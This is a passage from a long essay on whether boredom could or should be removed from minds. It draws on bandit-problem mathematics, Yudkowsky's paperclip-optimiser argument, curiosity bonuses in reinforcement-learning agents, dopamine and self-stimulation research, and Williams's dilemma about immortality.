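At 11.9 she needs nearly 39 years to make up for what she loses in one day's trial. The rule still works if she can make as many trials as she likes. Her best pastime never gets worse and she has fewer days left as time passes, so once a trial isn't worth making, no later trial will be.

With 10,000 days ahead of her, she should search until she finds something worth about 11.88, which takes about 100 trials, or 1% of those days. With a million days, the search takes about 1,000 trials, or only 0.1% of them. Someone with an endless future would always have another trial worth making, but could make them less and less often.

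Mathematicians call problems like hers bandit problems, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) treats them as a general framework for making decisions over time under uncertainty. A gambler repeatedly chooses among machines whose average payouts are unknown, and learns about a machine only by playing it. Since even a good machine sometimes pays out badly, one trial is rarely enough. The usual measure of success is regret, the gap between what the gambler wins and what someone who always knew the best machine would win. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that, with a fixed set of machines whose odds never change, the lowest achievable regret grows logarithmically, as *Online Learning of Rested and Restless Bandits* (2011) reports. Regret after a million rounds is therefore only about twice what it was after the first thousand,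 because the gambler does much of the experimenting early.

This fits Yudkowsky's account of an efficient optimiser. *In Praise of Boredom* describes an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. At first it puts a lot of its resources into looking for better methods, but as the discoveries get smaller, it searches less and spends more time making paperclips by the best method it has found. Yudkowsky also wonders whether people get harder to bore as they age because they have less time left to use what they discover. The table suggests that they should, since someone whose best pastime is worth 11 should try something new with 200 days left but not with 100.

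### When pastimes change

Now suppose a pastime's worth can change. Each day there is a 1 in 100 chance that the one she has settled on becomes equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 12, perhaps because her friends move away or the lake fills with weed. Anything she finds now lasts 100 days on average, however long she lives, so she should accept any pastime worth more than about 10.9. Finding one takes about 11 trials, and when it changes she starts again. She therefore spends about a tenth of her days searching, and that share never falls. If changes came once in 10,000 days, the share would be about 1%, and it would never fall either.

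In *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) worked out how much a gambler must lose when the odds change over time. In their hard case, one slot machine is slightly better than the rest, and the better machine is chosen again at random at regular intervals. Regret is the gambler's shortfall compared with someone who always knows the best machine. If the total amount of change keeps growing in proportion to time, so does the unavoidable regret, and no strategy can close the gap. Old observations also become misleading, and discarding them means the gambler has to explore more.

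Faster change doesn't always justify more searching, though. If every pastime changed every night, nothing she learned today would help her tomorrow. Thompson sampling is a standard strategy that tries each option in proportion to how likely it seems to be the best. In *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022) found that it can do badly in a changing world because it ignores how soon information will go out of date. Their method gives short-lived information low priority, and it did better than Thompson sampling in every changing environment they simulated.

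Pastimes can also become less rewarding with repetition. *Rotting Infinitely Many-armed Bandits* (Kim, Vojnović and Yun, 2022) studies a gambler with an endless supply of untried machines, each of which pays less with every play. One example is a viewer who gets bored of watching the same content. Even a nearly perfect machine gets worse with play, so the gambler "must keep exploring new arms". The paper's strategy is to play a machine until an optimistic estimate of its payout falls below a threshold, then switch to a new one. If payouts range from 0 to 1 and each play can lower a machine's payout by up to 0.001, the threshold is about 0.9 over a long enough run.

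Habituation does the same to human pleasures, so removing it would take away one of the woman's two reasons to keep searching, leaving only changes in the world. Even with habituation, she might not need many new pastimes, because old favourites often become enjoyable again after a break, unlike Kim and colleagues' machines, which never recover.

She could still miss a change that happens somewhere else. Suppose the lake stays at 11, while the hills, which she tried long ago and scored at 4, rise to 12 because someone has built a path to a waterfall. She wouldn't discover this by staying at the lake. She would have to revisit places she had already rejected, often enough to keep up with changes. Boredom crudely pushes her to do this by making her enjoy the lake less, even though it is still good. Scheduled visits could do the same painlessly, but to plan them she would need some idea of how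 fast the world was changing, which she could learn only by going to look.

### Something like boredom

Yudkowsky agrees that any capable agent has to balance exploring against exploiting, but he denies that this will make it bored in the way people are. Several of his readers disagree. One argues that getting stuck in a repetitive routine is a common fault that stops agents from reaching their goals, so anything that has to do science or build spaceships will learn to avoid it. On this view, boredom is an instrumental value that almost every capable mind would acquire. An AI built to mine gold would never tire of digging, but it would drop a line of research that had stopped producing results.

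Both sides describe the woman correctly when pastimes change. She feels no discomfort and leaves because of a calculation, though an onlooker who saw her leave for something new every few months would probably say she gets bored. Kim and colleagues' gambler likewise needs only a number and a threshold to decide when to leave.

The two kinds of boredom lead to different behaviour in a world that doesn't change. The woman's efficient search ends at 11.88 and she stays with what she has found for decades, whereas an ordinary person would get restless within weeks. The reader who thinks all capable minds get bored accepts that the search stops once there is nothing left worth finding, but objects to Yudkowsky's example. He says expanding through a galaxy would need such large experiments that the exploring would last a very long time. That may be true, but Yudkowsky is worried about what happens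 after the exploring ends, when even an optimiser that had been curious for a million years could go on to make paperclips for a billion.

How soon a search for improvements runs out depends on the problem. Another reader suggested that an optimiser might never run out of things to work on, because some mathematical problems have no general method of solution. Someone else replied that such problems would seldom get in its way, since an agent needs to solve only particular cases and can often work around them. They also pointed to games, where weak players know few coherent strategies, middling players use many, and the best players converge on a handful. A specialist can finish Elden Ring, a video game designed to challenge even experts for hours, in less than seven minutes, much of it spent twitching on the spot to exploit a software fault. Games are good evidence about worlds with fixed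 rules, but weaker evidence about a world in which rivals keep changing the rules.

### The agent with a constant

*Against Against Boredom* offers a reason why boredom hurts. It describes an imaginary agent whose reward is the growth in the number of future states it can reach, plus a constant. If the constant is −3 and the number rises from 100 to 110, the reward is +7. If the number then stays at 110, the reward is −3, although nothing has got worse. The essay equates this penalty with boredom and suggests that the constant in humans is strongly negative.

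The essay appeals to simulated annealing, as Pearce does when he defends drugs as a way out of a rut. An agent that accepts only improvements will stop when no small change makes things better, even if a much better state exists elsewhere. If boredom makes staying there unpleasant, the agent may accept getting worse for a while and then find that better state.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Whether annealing accepts a step down depends on how much worse the new position is, and subtracting 3 from every position doesn't change those differences. Annealing also accepts fewer bad steps as the search goes on, until it accepts almost none. This pattern resembles a restless youth followed by a settled old age, so it supports Yudkowsky's account of efficient search better than it supports lifelong boredom.

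A negative constant can still encourage exploring, by making untried options look better than familiar ones. Suppose an agent learns from experience and gives everything it hasn't tried a provisional score of 0. It tries the lake, scores it 10, and never leaves, because 10 beats 0. If every experience scores 15 less, the lake gets −5, so the agent leaves for the untried hills, which are still at 0. It finds that the hills score −4 and moves on to the next untried place. It settles on the best place only after trying them all. Adding 15 instead would raise the lake's score to 25 and give the agent even less reason to leave.

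Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, tested artificial agents whose rewards were all raised or lowered by a constant. The shift doesn't change which behaviour is best, but it does change how an agent learns. In a maze whose only reward was in the far corner, an agent with lowered rewards learned faster than one that earned a bonus for visiting rarely seen squares. Raising the rewards made agents cautious, which helped when they had to learn from old records and couldn't test their guesses.

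Pearce's plan to raise every feeling by 15 points is the kind of shift that makes an agent more cautious. Unless people's expectations of untried things rose as well, the happier woman would be more likely to stay at the lake. But Sun and colleagues also show that shifting the rewards is equivalent to changing the agent's initial estimates. An agent that expects a lot from everything it hasn't tried explores just as much as one dissatisfied with everything it knows. Pearce could therefore remove boredom and keep people exploring by raising their expectations of untried things.

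To leave a lake worth 11.9, she would need an unrealistic hope that the hills were worth more, and she would nearly always be disappointed. Her hopes would also run out once she had tried everything, so in a changing world a designer would have to make sure they were renewed.

### Whether contented minds would lose out

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked why evolution might have made people so hard to satisfy. They put simulated agents in a small grid with food in one square. Some agents learned only from the reward itself, which was 1 for food and 0 for an ordinary empty square. Others compared each reward with an aspiration level, so that an empty square counted as negative. Others compared it with what they had come to expect, so that familiar food counted for less.

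In one experiment, the food moved every 1,250 steps over a lifetime of 5,000. The best plain agents collected about 840 units of food on average, while the best agents that both compared and habituated collected about 2,846. When the food moved, a plain agent kept rating the old square highly and was slow to give up on it, because finding nothing there carried no penalty. An agent that compared and habituated left sooner because it registered the empty square as worse than expected.

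Dubey and colleagues treat the reward an agent feels as a simple stand-in for its happiness, and by that measure the agents that ate best were less happy. An agent with an aspiration level below zero would be pleased with empty squares and probably never find the food. Setting the level too high also did harm, because everywhere then seemed terrible to the agent.

If minds like these competed for food, the contented ones would probably die out. But Dubey and colleagues' plain agents had no model of their surroundings and, apart from what they had learned, explored only by occasional random moves. A person who knew that food sometimes moves could check for it without being unhappy. Selection works against creatures that fail to search for food, so contentment is dangerous only when nothing else makes them search.

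In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a discussion of *Value is Fragile*, one commenter suggests that evolution may more easily produce a mind that never stops exploring than one that explores for a while and then stops, since the second also needs a way of knowing when to stop. Another says Yudkowsky's argument applies fully only to an AI without rivals. In a longer version of that comment, the same person says that spiders, sea urchins and most fish, which seem not to mind monotony, tend to have small brains, short lives and many offspring, and to live in a narrow range of conditions. Parrots, dogs and humans, which suffer from boredom, live longer, in surroundings that change enough to make learning worthwhile. The commenter thinks curiosity will survive as long as intelligent beings compete, because they will keep changing the world for one another.

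The comparison is suggestive but informal. Its author judged which animals don't mind monotony mainly by how little they move. It also shows only that animals that learn get bored, and some other way of exploring might have served them equally well.

Competition doesn't always favour minds that explore, either. The reader who wrote about games adds that in simulations where programs compete for computing resources, the winners are often simple, fast copiers that don't think at all. Thinking uses a lot of those resources, but experiments in which agents evolve to be more intelligent usually don't count that use against them. A civilisation that relied on rivalry to preserve curiosity might find that its rivals were fast copiers with no curiosity.

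Whether contented people would lose out therefore depends on who their rivals are. *Utopic Nightmares* imagines a single civilisation in full control of its surroundings, which could settle down with nobody to displace it.

### Letting machines do the searching

A follow-up to *Utopic Nightmares*, in the discussion under *Against Against Boredom*, says that in a more realistic version of that future, people would leave the optimising to an AI. This could help the woman at the lake a great deal. She loses 5.9 by trying something new when her best pastime is worth 11.9, but she would lose almost nothing if a machine could predict how she would like the alternatives. She could keep her current pastime until the machine found one worth 11.95, and even that small gain would be worth having. Yudkowsky also allows that an efficient agent can often find things out by thinking instead of trying them.

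The machine would have to know what she would enjoy. It could test each pastime on simulated copies of her, but if the copies were conscious, they would live through all the bad days she avoided. A good enough theory of her tastes, if one exists, would make the copies unnecessary.

A participant in the discussion objected that people in such a world would be like pets to the AI. The essayist thought this made the AI too human, and suggested something more like a benevolent god with no desires of its own. This reply addresses fears about the AI's motives, but it does less to answer someone who dislikes a pet's position even when the owner is kind. Pet dogs live longer than their ancestors did because of what vets have learned, without the dogs learning any of it. The woman's days would likewise get better without her understanding any more than she does now.

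She could avoid some of this by occasionally checking the machine's work. She has no curiosity, but she wants good days, so checking would be worth the effort for the same reason that an occasional trial is. If she stopped checking because the machine had always been right, she would depend on it almost as completely as the dog depends on its owner.

The participants also disagreed about whether people could tell that they were stuck. The essayist first said that a precise enough understanding of emotions would let people recognise when they had reached only a local best. The other participant replied that the only way to recognise a local best is to walk far enough away from it. A few days later the essayist said instead that people with complete control over their minds could redefine the scale, "so where you're standing goes as high as your program allows".

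For a hedonist, this almost ends the argument. If a pastime's worth is just how much she enjoys it, an engineer can raise her enjoyment of the lake from 10 to 12 in an afternoon, and searching for another pastime could do no better. Searching matters only if worth includes something the engineer can't set, such as whether she has enough to eat or whether her beliefs are true. Dubey and colleagues separate enjoyment from these other things in their agents. Changing the reward an agent feels makes it happier or sadder, but doesn't put food in an empty square.

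### Curiosity rewards in artificial agents

Programmers have tried to give artificial agents something like a novelty drive. In work from about 2016 to 2019, they added a bonus to an agent's ordinary reward when the agent visited a rarely seen situation or failed to predict what would happen next. A well-known version, Random Network Distillation, uses two neural networks. One stays fixed, and the other learns to imitate its output in the situations the agent has met. The bonus is the difference between their outputs, which is large in unfamiliar situations and shrinks towards zero in familiar ones. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, credit such bonuses with good results in Atari games, though the bonuses require extra computation.

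The best-known failure from those years is the noisy TV. An agent earns a bonus for whatever it can't predict, and its maze contains a television showing random pictures. Because it can never predict the next picture, it may watch indefinitely. A person would soon get bored, because there is nothing to learn from random pictures. In Seiler and Dan's terms, the agent has an appetite for the unexpected but lacks the hunger that would drive it away from the screen. A designer who removed human boredom but kept a crude taste for surprise might produce a similar mind.

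Sun and colleagues pointed out that an agent gets the bonus for finding a new place only after visiting it, so the bonus gives it little reason to make the first visit. Random Network Distillation, which uses such a bonus, worked much better when they also subtracted a constant from the agent's rewards, a change something like adding dissatisfaction to curiosity.

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tested whether agents need a separate reward for curiosity. They trained a language model to choose among three slot machines and rewarded it only for its winnings. The odds stayed the same for a random number of rounds and then changed. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1, the model scored about 0.70 when the odds lasted 30 rounds on average, compared with 0.61 for Thompson sampling. When the odds changed after every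 round, it scored about 0.04, little better than chance. Cutting its memory from 1,024 tokens to 32 also reduced its score to chance. In a grid where it had to reach a goal, it again did well only when the layout stayed the same for a while and it could remember the layout.

Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration can emerge from the pursuit of reward alone when a situation recurs and the agent remembers it. They compare the model to a child playing hide-and-seek who checks unfamiliar places because she wants to win later rounds. Unlike the child, the model learned when exploring leads to more reward by training on records of random play, which already supplied a great deal of exploration.

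Nishimori and colleagues isolate the effect of a second try. Suppose only one of two machines pays, and there is a 75% chance that it is the right-hand one. An agent with one try should always choose the right-hand machine. If it gets two tries and keeps the better result, but must fix the odds of its choices beforehand, it should choose that machine only three-quarters of the time. This raises its chance of winning from 75% to about 81%. The agent benefits from varying its choices even though it has no taste for variety, because a second try on the same machine can't add anything to the first.

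A learning program built on this idea beat a standard method, which gives a bonus for acting unpredictably, on a set of simplified Atari games. The program did best with the equivalent of 1.2 to 1.4 tries, so a little of this encouragement was enough. On Craftax, a larger and more open-ended game, it roughly matched a carefully tuned version of the standard method.

These experiments are good evidence that a mind can explore well without a drive for novelty. They also support Yudkowsky's prediction that exploring fades once it is no longer useful, since Nishimori and colleagues' agent settles on the best option when no uncertainty is left. But in each case the programmers had decided in advance what counted as winning, so the agents only had to find better ways to win and never had to discover a new kind of thing to want. Millgram thinks boredom helps people make that kind of discovery, as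 when someone tires of a successful career and takes up the cello. The woman at the lake has the same limitation as the agents, because she can calculate which pastime is best on a scale from 0 to 12 but can't learn from the calculation that she has been using the wrong scale.

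## Whether boredom can be removed without removing anything else

The woman at the lake is imaginary, so she can lose the discomfort of boredom, the fading of her pleasure or her desire for new things one at a time. In a real brain, the same cells and chemicals may serve all three, so removing one might damage the others. The evidence on whether they can be separated comes mostly from rats with electrodes in their brains, patients with brain damage or Parkinson's disease, and students left alone in empty rooms.

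### The rats at the lever

Pearce's belief that happiness need never fade began with animals that stimulated their own brains, an effect James Olds and Peter Milner reported in 1954. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the part of an open field where it had earlier received a pulse of current through an electrode in its brain. The experimenters quickly built a device that let the rat switch on the current itself, and it did so energetically and persistently. They never confirmed the exact position of the electrode's tip, though an x-ray suggested it was in or near the septal area, deep in the forebrain.

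A recent burst of electrical brain stimulation makes a rat work harder for the next one, according to *Dopamine and Beyond*. Rats lose interest in food once they have eaten enough, but stimulation doesn't sate them in this way. *Validation and extension of the reward-mountain model* notes that they will work tirelessly for a strong enough current.

This is weak evidence that the pleasure never fades. Lever-pressing measures how hard an animal will work, not whether the thousandth pulse feels as good as the first. An animal might keep working for something it enjoys less and less, as many smokers do. In his last paper, Olds left open whether the rats had felt pleasure at all.

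Human patients can describe how brain stimulation feels. The most famous is B-19, a 24-year-old man whom the psychiatrist Robert Heath was treating for depression. Heath was also trying to change B-19's attraction to men, an aim that doctors now regard as unethical. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* reports that B-19 stimulated himself some 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested vigorously when it ended. Heath wrote that the current gave him "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth", but never quoted B-19 as saying that it felt good. The current also increased B-19's desire for sex rather than satisfying it.

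### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has an explanation for how someone could press a button 1,500 times without enjoying it much. He distinguishes wanting a reward (being drawn to it or to a reminder of it) from liking it (the pleasure of having it). *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes the experiments that led him to this distinction.

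In the 1980s, most researchers thought that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge tested this by watching rats' faces, since rats, like babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. He and his colleagues destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. This stopped the rats from wanting rewards but not from liking them. They never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, yet they licked their lips as much as ever when someone put a sweet solution in their mouths. They could even learn to dislike the taste.

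Something similar seems to happen in people. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine cells, and some patients lose interest in food, but they still give sugar and milkshakes normal ratings when they taste them. Wanting doesn't have to be conscious. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They insisted that both were worthless, but kept pressing the cocaine button more often.

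In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein used electrodes to stimulate rats in the lateral hypothalamus, a classic site for self-stimulation. The rats ate at least four times as much as normal, but their facial reactions to sweet tastes showed no more pleasure than usual and, if anything, more disgust. The current itself might still have felt good. In 2008, Schlaepfer and colleagues put electrodes in the nucleus accumbens of depressed patients, close to where Heath had put B-19's. Most of the patients couldn't tell whether the current was on. One man remarked that he was in Cologne, had never seen its cathedral and planned to go, and he went the day after his operation. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again after twelve years.

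So a rat that keeps pressing a lever shows that it wants the current. Pearce infers that it is in unfading bliss, but the experiments don't show this. Wanting can even grow as pleasure shrinks. On Robinson and Berridge's theory, repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems react more and more strongly to reminders of the drug, for months or years after they stop, even though they like the drug no more than before, or less. An electrode of this kind might leave the woman at the lake unable to refuse another round, whether or not she enjoyed it.

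Pearce could find better support in work on small brain regions called hedonic hotspots. Injecting an opioid into about one cubic millimetre of a rat's nucleus accumbens at least doubles the rat's signs of pleasure at a sweet taste. Dopamine stimulation in the same spot makes the rat want to eat more without making the taste any nicer. Pleasure therefore has some mechanisms of its own, which an engineer might be able to strengthen. But the effect might not last, since people who take opioids regularly develop a strong tolerance to them.

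### Does more dopamine make people more curious?

Pearce thinks more dopamine would help keep happy people out of a rut. On HedWeb, he cites the effects of dopamine-blocking tranquillisers and the excitement over a "novelty-loving" gene for the D4 dopamine receptor.

Pearce's best evidence comes from patients with Parkinson's disease who had not yet taken any medicine for it. *Individual differences in approach-avoidance aptitude* summarises a study by Bódi and colleagues in which these patients scored lower than healthy people on a novelty-seeking questionnaire. After 12 weeks on drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors, they scored about the same as healthy people. Pearce would predict this result, though some of the change may be because patients who can move more easily have more reason to look forward to new things.

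Studies of people's choices tend to find the reverse. In a 2026 experiment, *Dopamine depletion in Parkinson’s increases directed but not random exploration*, people clicked on tiles to collect rewards, choosing each turn between a new tile and one they knew. Patients off levodopa, a drug that the brain turns into dopamine, had the least dopamine and explored the most. They returned to a known tile only 3% of the time, compared with 16% for patients on the drug and 26% for healthy people.

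*Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making* reports a study in which 31 people took levodopa, the dopamine blocker haloperidol and a placebo on different occasions, and played 300 rounds of a slot-machine game each time. On levodopa, they deliberately tried the machine they knew least about on about 3% fewer of the rounds than on the placebo. Haloperidol made no detectable difference, which doesn't fit Pearce's point about tranquillisers, though patients take these drugs for much longer. In *Dopamine blockade impairs the exploration-exploitation trade-off in rats*, Cinotti, Fresno and colleagues (2019) found that dopamine blockers greatly increased the number of random choices without impairing learning. The rats' choices became erratic rather than repetitive, though that doesn't mean the rats became more curious.

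These findings can perhaps be reconciled with the questionnaires. If dopamine makes people want rewards more in general, then in a game where exploring means passing up a known prize, it will make them keep choosing that prize. The same effect might lead an apathetic patient who rarely leaves the house to take up a new hobby. In both cases, dopamine doesn't seem to control curiosity specifically.

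The evidence linking the D4 gene to novelty-seeking is weaker. *Dopamine in Sports* describes a pooled analysis of 20 studies with 3,907 participants. Thirteen studies linked the longer versions of the gene to more novelty-seeking, seven found the opposite, and overall there was no significant association. A later analysis of 36 studies also found no association for that part of the gene, but it did find one for a different variation in the same gene. If real, that association would account for at most 3% of the differences between people. *The complex genetics and biology of human temperament* (Cloninger, Cloninger and colleagues, 2019) reports that more than 700 genes influence temperament. Parents who picked one version of D4 for their child would change the child's curiosity very little, if at all.

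Too much dopamine stimulation can also narrow a person's interests. In *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, about 45% of people with Parkinson's reported at least one impulsive habit, such as binge eating (23.2%), compulsive shopping (15.1%) or "hobbyism" (14.7%). All these habits were more common among people taking drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors than among those who had never taken them. The review *Non-Motor Symptoms* gives a figure of 14%, presumably because it counts only disorders and not every habit a patient admits to. It also reports that many patients hide the problem. Such patients often score higher on novelty-seeking than other people with Parkinson's, according to *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, so a high score evidently doesn't guarantee a broad range of interests.

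One of these habits, called punding, closely resembles Peer's absorption in making table legs in Egan's novel. *Dopamine Receptors and Parkinson's Disease* describes it as an intense and unproductive fascination with common objects, in which patients endlessly sort, collect, tidy or use a computer. Punders tend to be on higher doses, and cutting the dose helps. The drug makes repetition absorbing, but it is far from clear that the patients are happy.

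There is slight evidence that the drugs may even dull pleasure. In *Dopamine Agonist Increases Risk Taking but Blunts Reward-Related Brain Activity* (Riba, Krämer and colleagues, 2008), healthy volunteers took either a placebo or pramipexole, which stimulates dopamine receptors. Those on the drug made riskier choices in a lottery, but parts of their reward system responded less to unexpectedly large wins. Riba and colleagues suggest that patients who gamble may be chasing bigger wins to make up for the weaker response. A scan can't measure how pleased somebody is, but a weaker response to reward is not what Pearce would hope to see.

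### What bored people do

To remove boredom and nothing else, an engineer would also need to know what boredom contributes to behaviour. The best-known experiments are in Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues (2014), *Just think*, which reports 11 studies of people left alone for 6 to 15 minutes with nothing to do but think. Most didn't enjoy it much. Fifteen people asked to entertain themselves at home with their thoughts rated their enjoyment at 3.2 on a nine-point scale, while another 15, who were allowed to read, listen to music or browse the web, rated theirs at 6.9.

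In one study, Wilson and colleagues gave students a mild electric shock and asked whether, if they had $5, they would pay some of it to avoid another. They then left each student alone for 15 minutes with a button that delivered the same shock. Among the 42 who had said they would pay, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women pressed it at least once. One man pressed it 190 times. The researchers concluded that many people would rather do something unpleasant than nothing.

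In their reply, *Is thinking really aversive?*, Fox and colleagues pointed out that 57% of participants never shocked themselves and only 17% did so more than twice. Since a shock presumably lasts a second or two, nearly everyone spent nearly all of the time thinking. Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues answered in *Would you fund this movie?* (2014) that they had expected people to enjoy thinking and that their results had surprised them. This reasonably defends their good faith, but it doesn't explain why anyone pressed the button.

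In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022) ran four experiments with 254 people to test whether those who shock themselves while thinking are trying to escape their thoughts. In the first, 70 participants could choose among four buttons, which gave a familiar shock, a weaker one, a stronger one or one of random strength. Someone who only wanted a distraction could have used the weakest. But 62 of the 70 shocked themselves, and most of them tried every kind. In a later experiment, the researchers helped some people think pleasant thoughts, and these people shocked themselves as much as those with unpleasant thoughts.

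Eder and colleagues think that many participants were curious about the shocks and how they would react to them. Having four different buttons may have encouraged this by giving people more to wonder about than a single button would. Boredom probably contributed too, since participants who gave themselves more shocks rated the period as both more boring and more exciting (both correlations were about 0.3). But in Wilson's original study, those who pressed the button were no more bored than those who didn't.

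If curiosity was the main motive, many of these people would still have pressed the button without the unpleasant feeling of boredom, which would give Pearce's view some support.

More recent research links boredom to taking in little information. In *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task*, people used a web page with two buttons that led to more or less monotonous images or other stimulation. Over four experiments, they tended to avoid the more monotonous option, mainly because it offered so little information. *A reduced perception of sensory information is linked with elevated boredom* (2025) studied people with and without attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder and found that the less information a person perceived in a stimulus, the more it bored them. Confusing surroundings can also bore people, as Seiler and Dan note, perhaps because people can't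 take in much information from those either.

On this account, boredom helps keep the brain supplied with usable information, and it depends more on how much someone is taking in than on how pleasant things are. That supports Gorman's view that a supply of pleasures won't prevent boredom. If an engineer stopped the woman's lunch from losing its taste, the jokes she already knew by heart would still bore her.

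### People who seem not to get bored

People with severe amnesia still tire of a food as they eat it, though their condition might look like a natural version of the pill that makes every swim feel like the first. Amnesic patients who can't remember having just eaten will eat several meals in quick succession, according to *Interactions between metabolic, reward and cognitive processes in appetite control*. Tiring of a food in this way is called sensory-specific satiety, a fall in the pleasantness of one food compared with others, and *Savoring Satiety* explains that it happens however full the eater is. *Sensory specific satiety* reports that it persists in amnesic patients over multiple meals, so it doesn't depend on remembering the last one. A pill that erased only the woman's memories might therefore leave her puzzled that she wasn't enjoying a delicious lunch more, since she would believe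 she was tasting it for the first time.

It is harder to establish whether such patients get bored. Henry Molaison, known as H.M., lost the ability to form new memories after surgeons removed part of both temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy. *Hunger, Satiety, and Their Vulnerabilities* reports that he never complained of hunger when testing ran well past his mealtimes. When researchers asked him to rate his hunger before and after meals for six days, he gave about 50 out of 100 each time, whereas eight other people reported feeling fuller after eating. He may have had trouble reading his own bodily state. Even if he had never complained of boredom, he might still have felt it.

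People with damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to start actions, may sit doing nothing without seeming to mind. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* describes a syndrome in which patients lose nearly all initiative, report "mental emptiness" and drop their old interests. Someone else can rouse them for a while, but when left alone they may stay quietly in the same place all day, according to *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy*. The researchers in that study also watched patients with a form of dementia that affects the frontal lobes, who did not explore even in a room stocked with their favourite food, drinks, magazines and music.

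*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* describes KD, a 41-year-old man who became apathetic after strokes on both sides of his brain. He recovered physically within days, but he lost his job and couldn't rouse himself to claim unemployment benefit. He had loved music, yet when he moved flat he never set up his music system because he "couldn't be bothered". He spent most of the day at home waiting for his flatmates to come back and cook. He didn't complain of low mood and showed little concern about the change, though he mentioned that his friends thought he had become boring.

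KD seems to have lost much of the discomfort that most people would feel when idle, but he also lost most of his motivation to act. According to the paper's title, dopamine reversed his insensitivity to reward, so the loss of motivation was not permanent.

Pearce would point instead to people with lifelong high spirits, such as Jo Cameron, whose case is more encouraging than KD's. He reports that she is free of anxiety, depression and pain, but a person can be free of all three and still get bored.

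### Which edits look possible in a human brain

The most encouraging evidence is for making people notice finer differences. People already vary in how much information they get from the same stimulus, and those who get more are less bored by it. Even trivial differences can affect pleasure. *Sensory specific satiety* mentions an early experiment in which how much people liked chocolates depended on which colour they had been eating, though the chocolates differed only in colour. If training or a drug helped the woman see more in the water, she might stay interested for longer without giving anything up. But this is a guess based on correlations, and she would still eventually run out of new details to notice.

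An engineer could probably also turn the desire for new things up or down a little, as levodopa seems to. Removing it completely while leaving every other desire intact seems harder. The rats without dopamine stopped pursuing anything, and KD lost interest in his friends and his music as well as in everything unfamiliar.

The effects of opioids in the brain's hedonic hotspots make it plausible that habituation to a single pleasure could be stopped for a short period, but a pleasure that lasted for centuries would have to overcome the brain's tendency to adjust to whatever keeps happening. False novelty looks easier to produce but harder to live with. Amnesia makes familiar things seem new but removes most of a person's past, and punding suggests that a drug can make sorting buttons feel fascinating.

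The edit Pearce most needs would remove the unpleasant feeling of boredom and keep everything else. Research gives some reason to think this is possible, because boredom and curiosity seem to be separate motives and liking can survive without wanting. But the patients who come closest to living without the feeling have also lost their initiative. Strokes damage the brain imprecisely, so a more precise intervention might still remove the feeling and spare initiative. No known person has lost only the feeling of boredom and lived an otherwise normal life.

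Much of this difficulty comes from how mammals happen to have evolved. Dopamine helps control both movement and motivation, which is why Parkinson's disease can affect both. A programmer who builds a mind from scratch doesn't have to use one chemical for several jobs. If the drive for novelty is a separate bonus, as in the artificial agents described earlier, the programmer can easily delete it. Stopping exploration would be harder in a mind like Rentschler and Roberts's language model, which had no separate drive for novelty. The programmer would have to change what the model had learned about winning.

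## Whether a very long life would use up what is interesting

An engineer who could cleanly delete the drive for novelty would still need a reason to do it. One reason would be that new things run out. Suppose the woman at the lake keeps the drive and lives for a million years, but sees everything that could interest her in the first ten thousand. She would spend the other 99% of her life wanting new things when none were left, and *Utopic Nightmares* would be right that she should stop wanting them. If new things never run out, she can keep the drive without that frustration, and the case for removing it would need other grounds, such as the falling returns to search.

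### Williams's dilemma

Bernard Williams thought that anyone who keeps the same character must eventually run out of new things, and that Elina Makropulos had reached that point after three centuries. By character he meant the projects and attitudes that a person's life is about. *Immortal Curiosity* (Tanyi and Karlander, 2013) sets out his argument as a dilemma. If Elina's character stays the same, only a limited range of experiences will ever be worth having for her. In an endless life she will have them all and satisfy every desire that gave her a reason to go on. If her character keeps changing, new desires will replace the old ones, but she can't look forward now to satisfying desires that have nothing to do with those she has.

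Most people change gradually, which seems to avoid the problem Williams raises. Tanyi and Karlander defend him with his later view that a future desire gives me a reason now only if I could reach it by sound deliberation from what I already care about. Before his conversion, Saul couldn't have reasoned his way to the faith he held as Paul, so the prospect of Paul's life gave him no reason to go on living. Someone choosing eternity all at once would have to justify it from the desires they have today, but someone who renewed their life a century at a time could rely on whatever they cared about by then. Tanyi and Karlander reply that a person's character also includes things they cannot bring themselves to do, which limits how far they can change, though both admit it is unclear how rigid these limits are. A real person would probably face a choice more like the century-by-century one, since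 even Elina's elixir came in doses of 300 years.

The other half of the dilemma depends on how limited a person's interests are if their character stays stable. *Immortality and Boredom* (Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) quotes the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who expects that after perhaps a million years of mathematics you would meet a problem you had never solved and think "so what?" If Kagan is right, you could lose interest long before you ran out of new things.

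### Pleasures that come back

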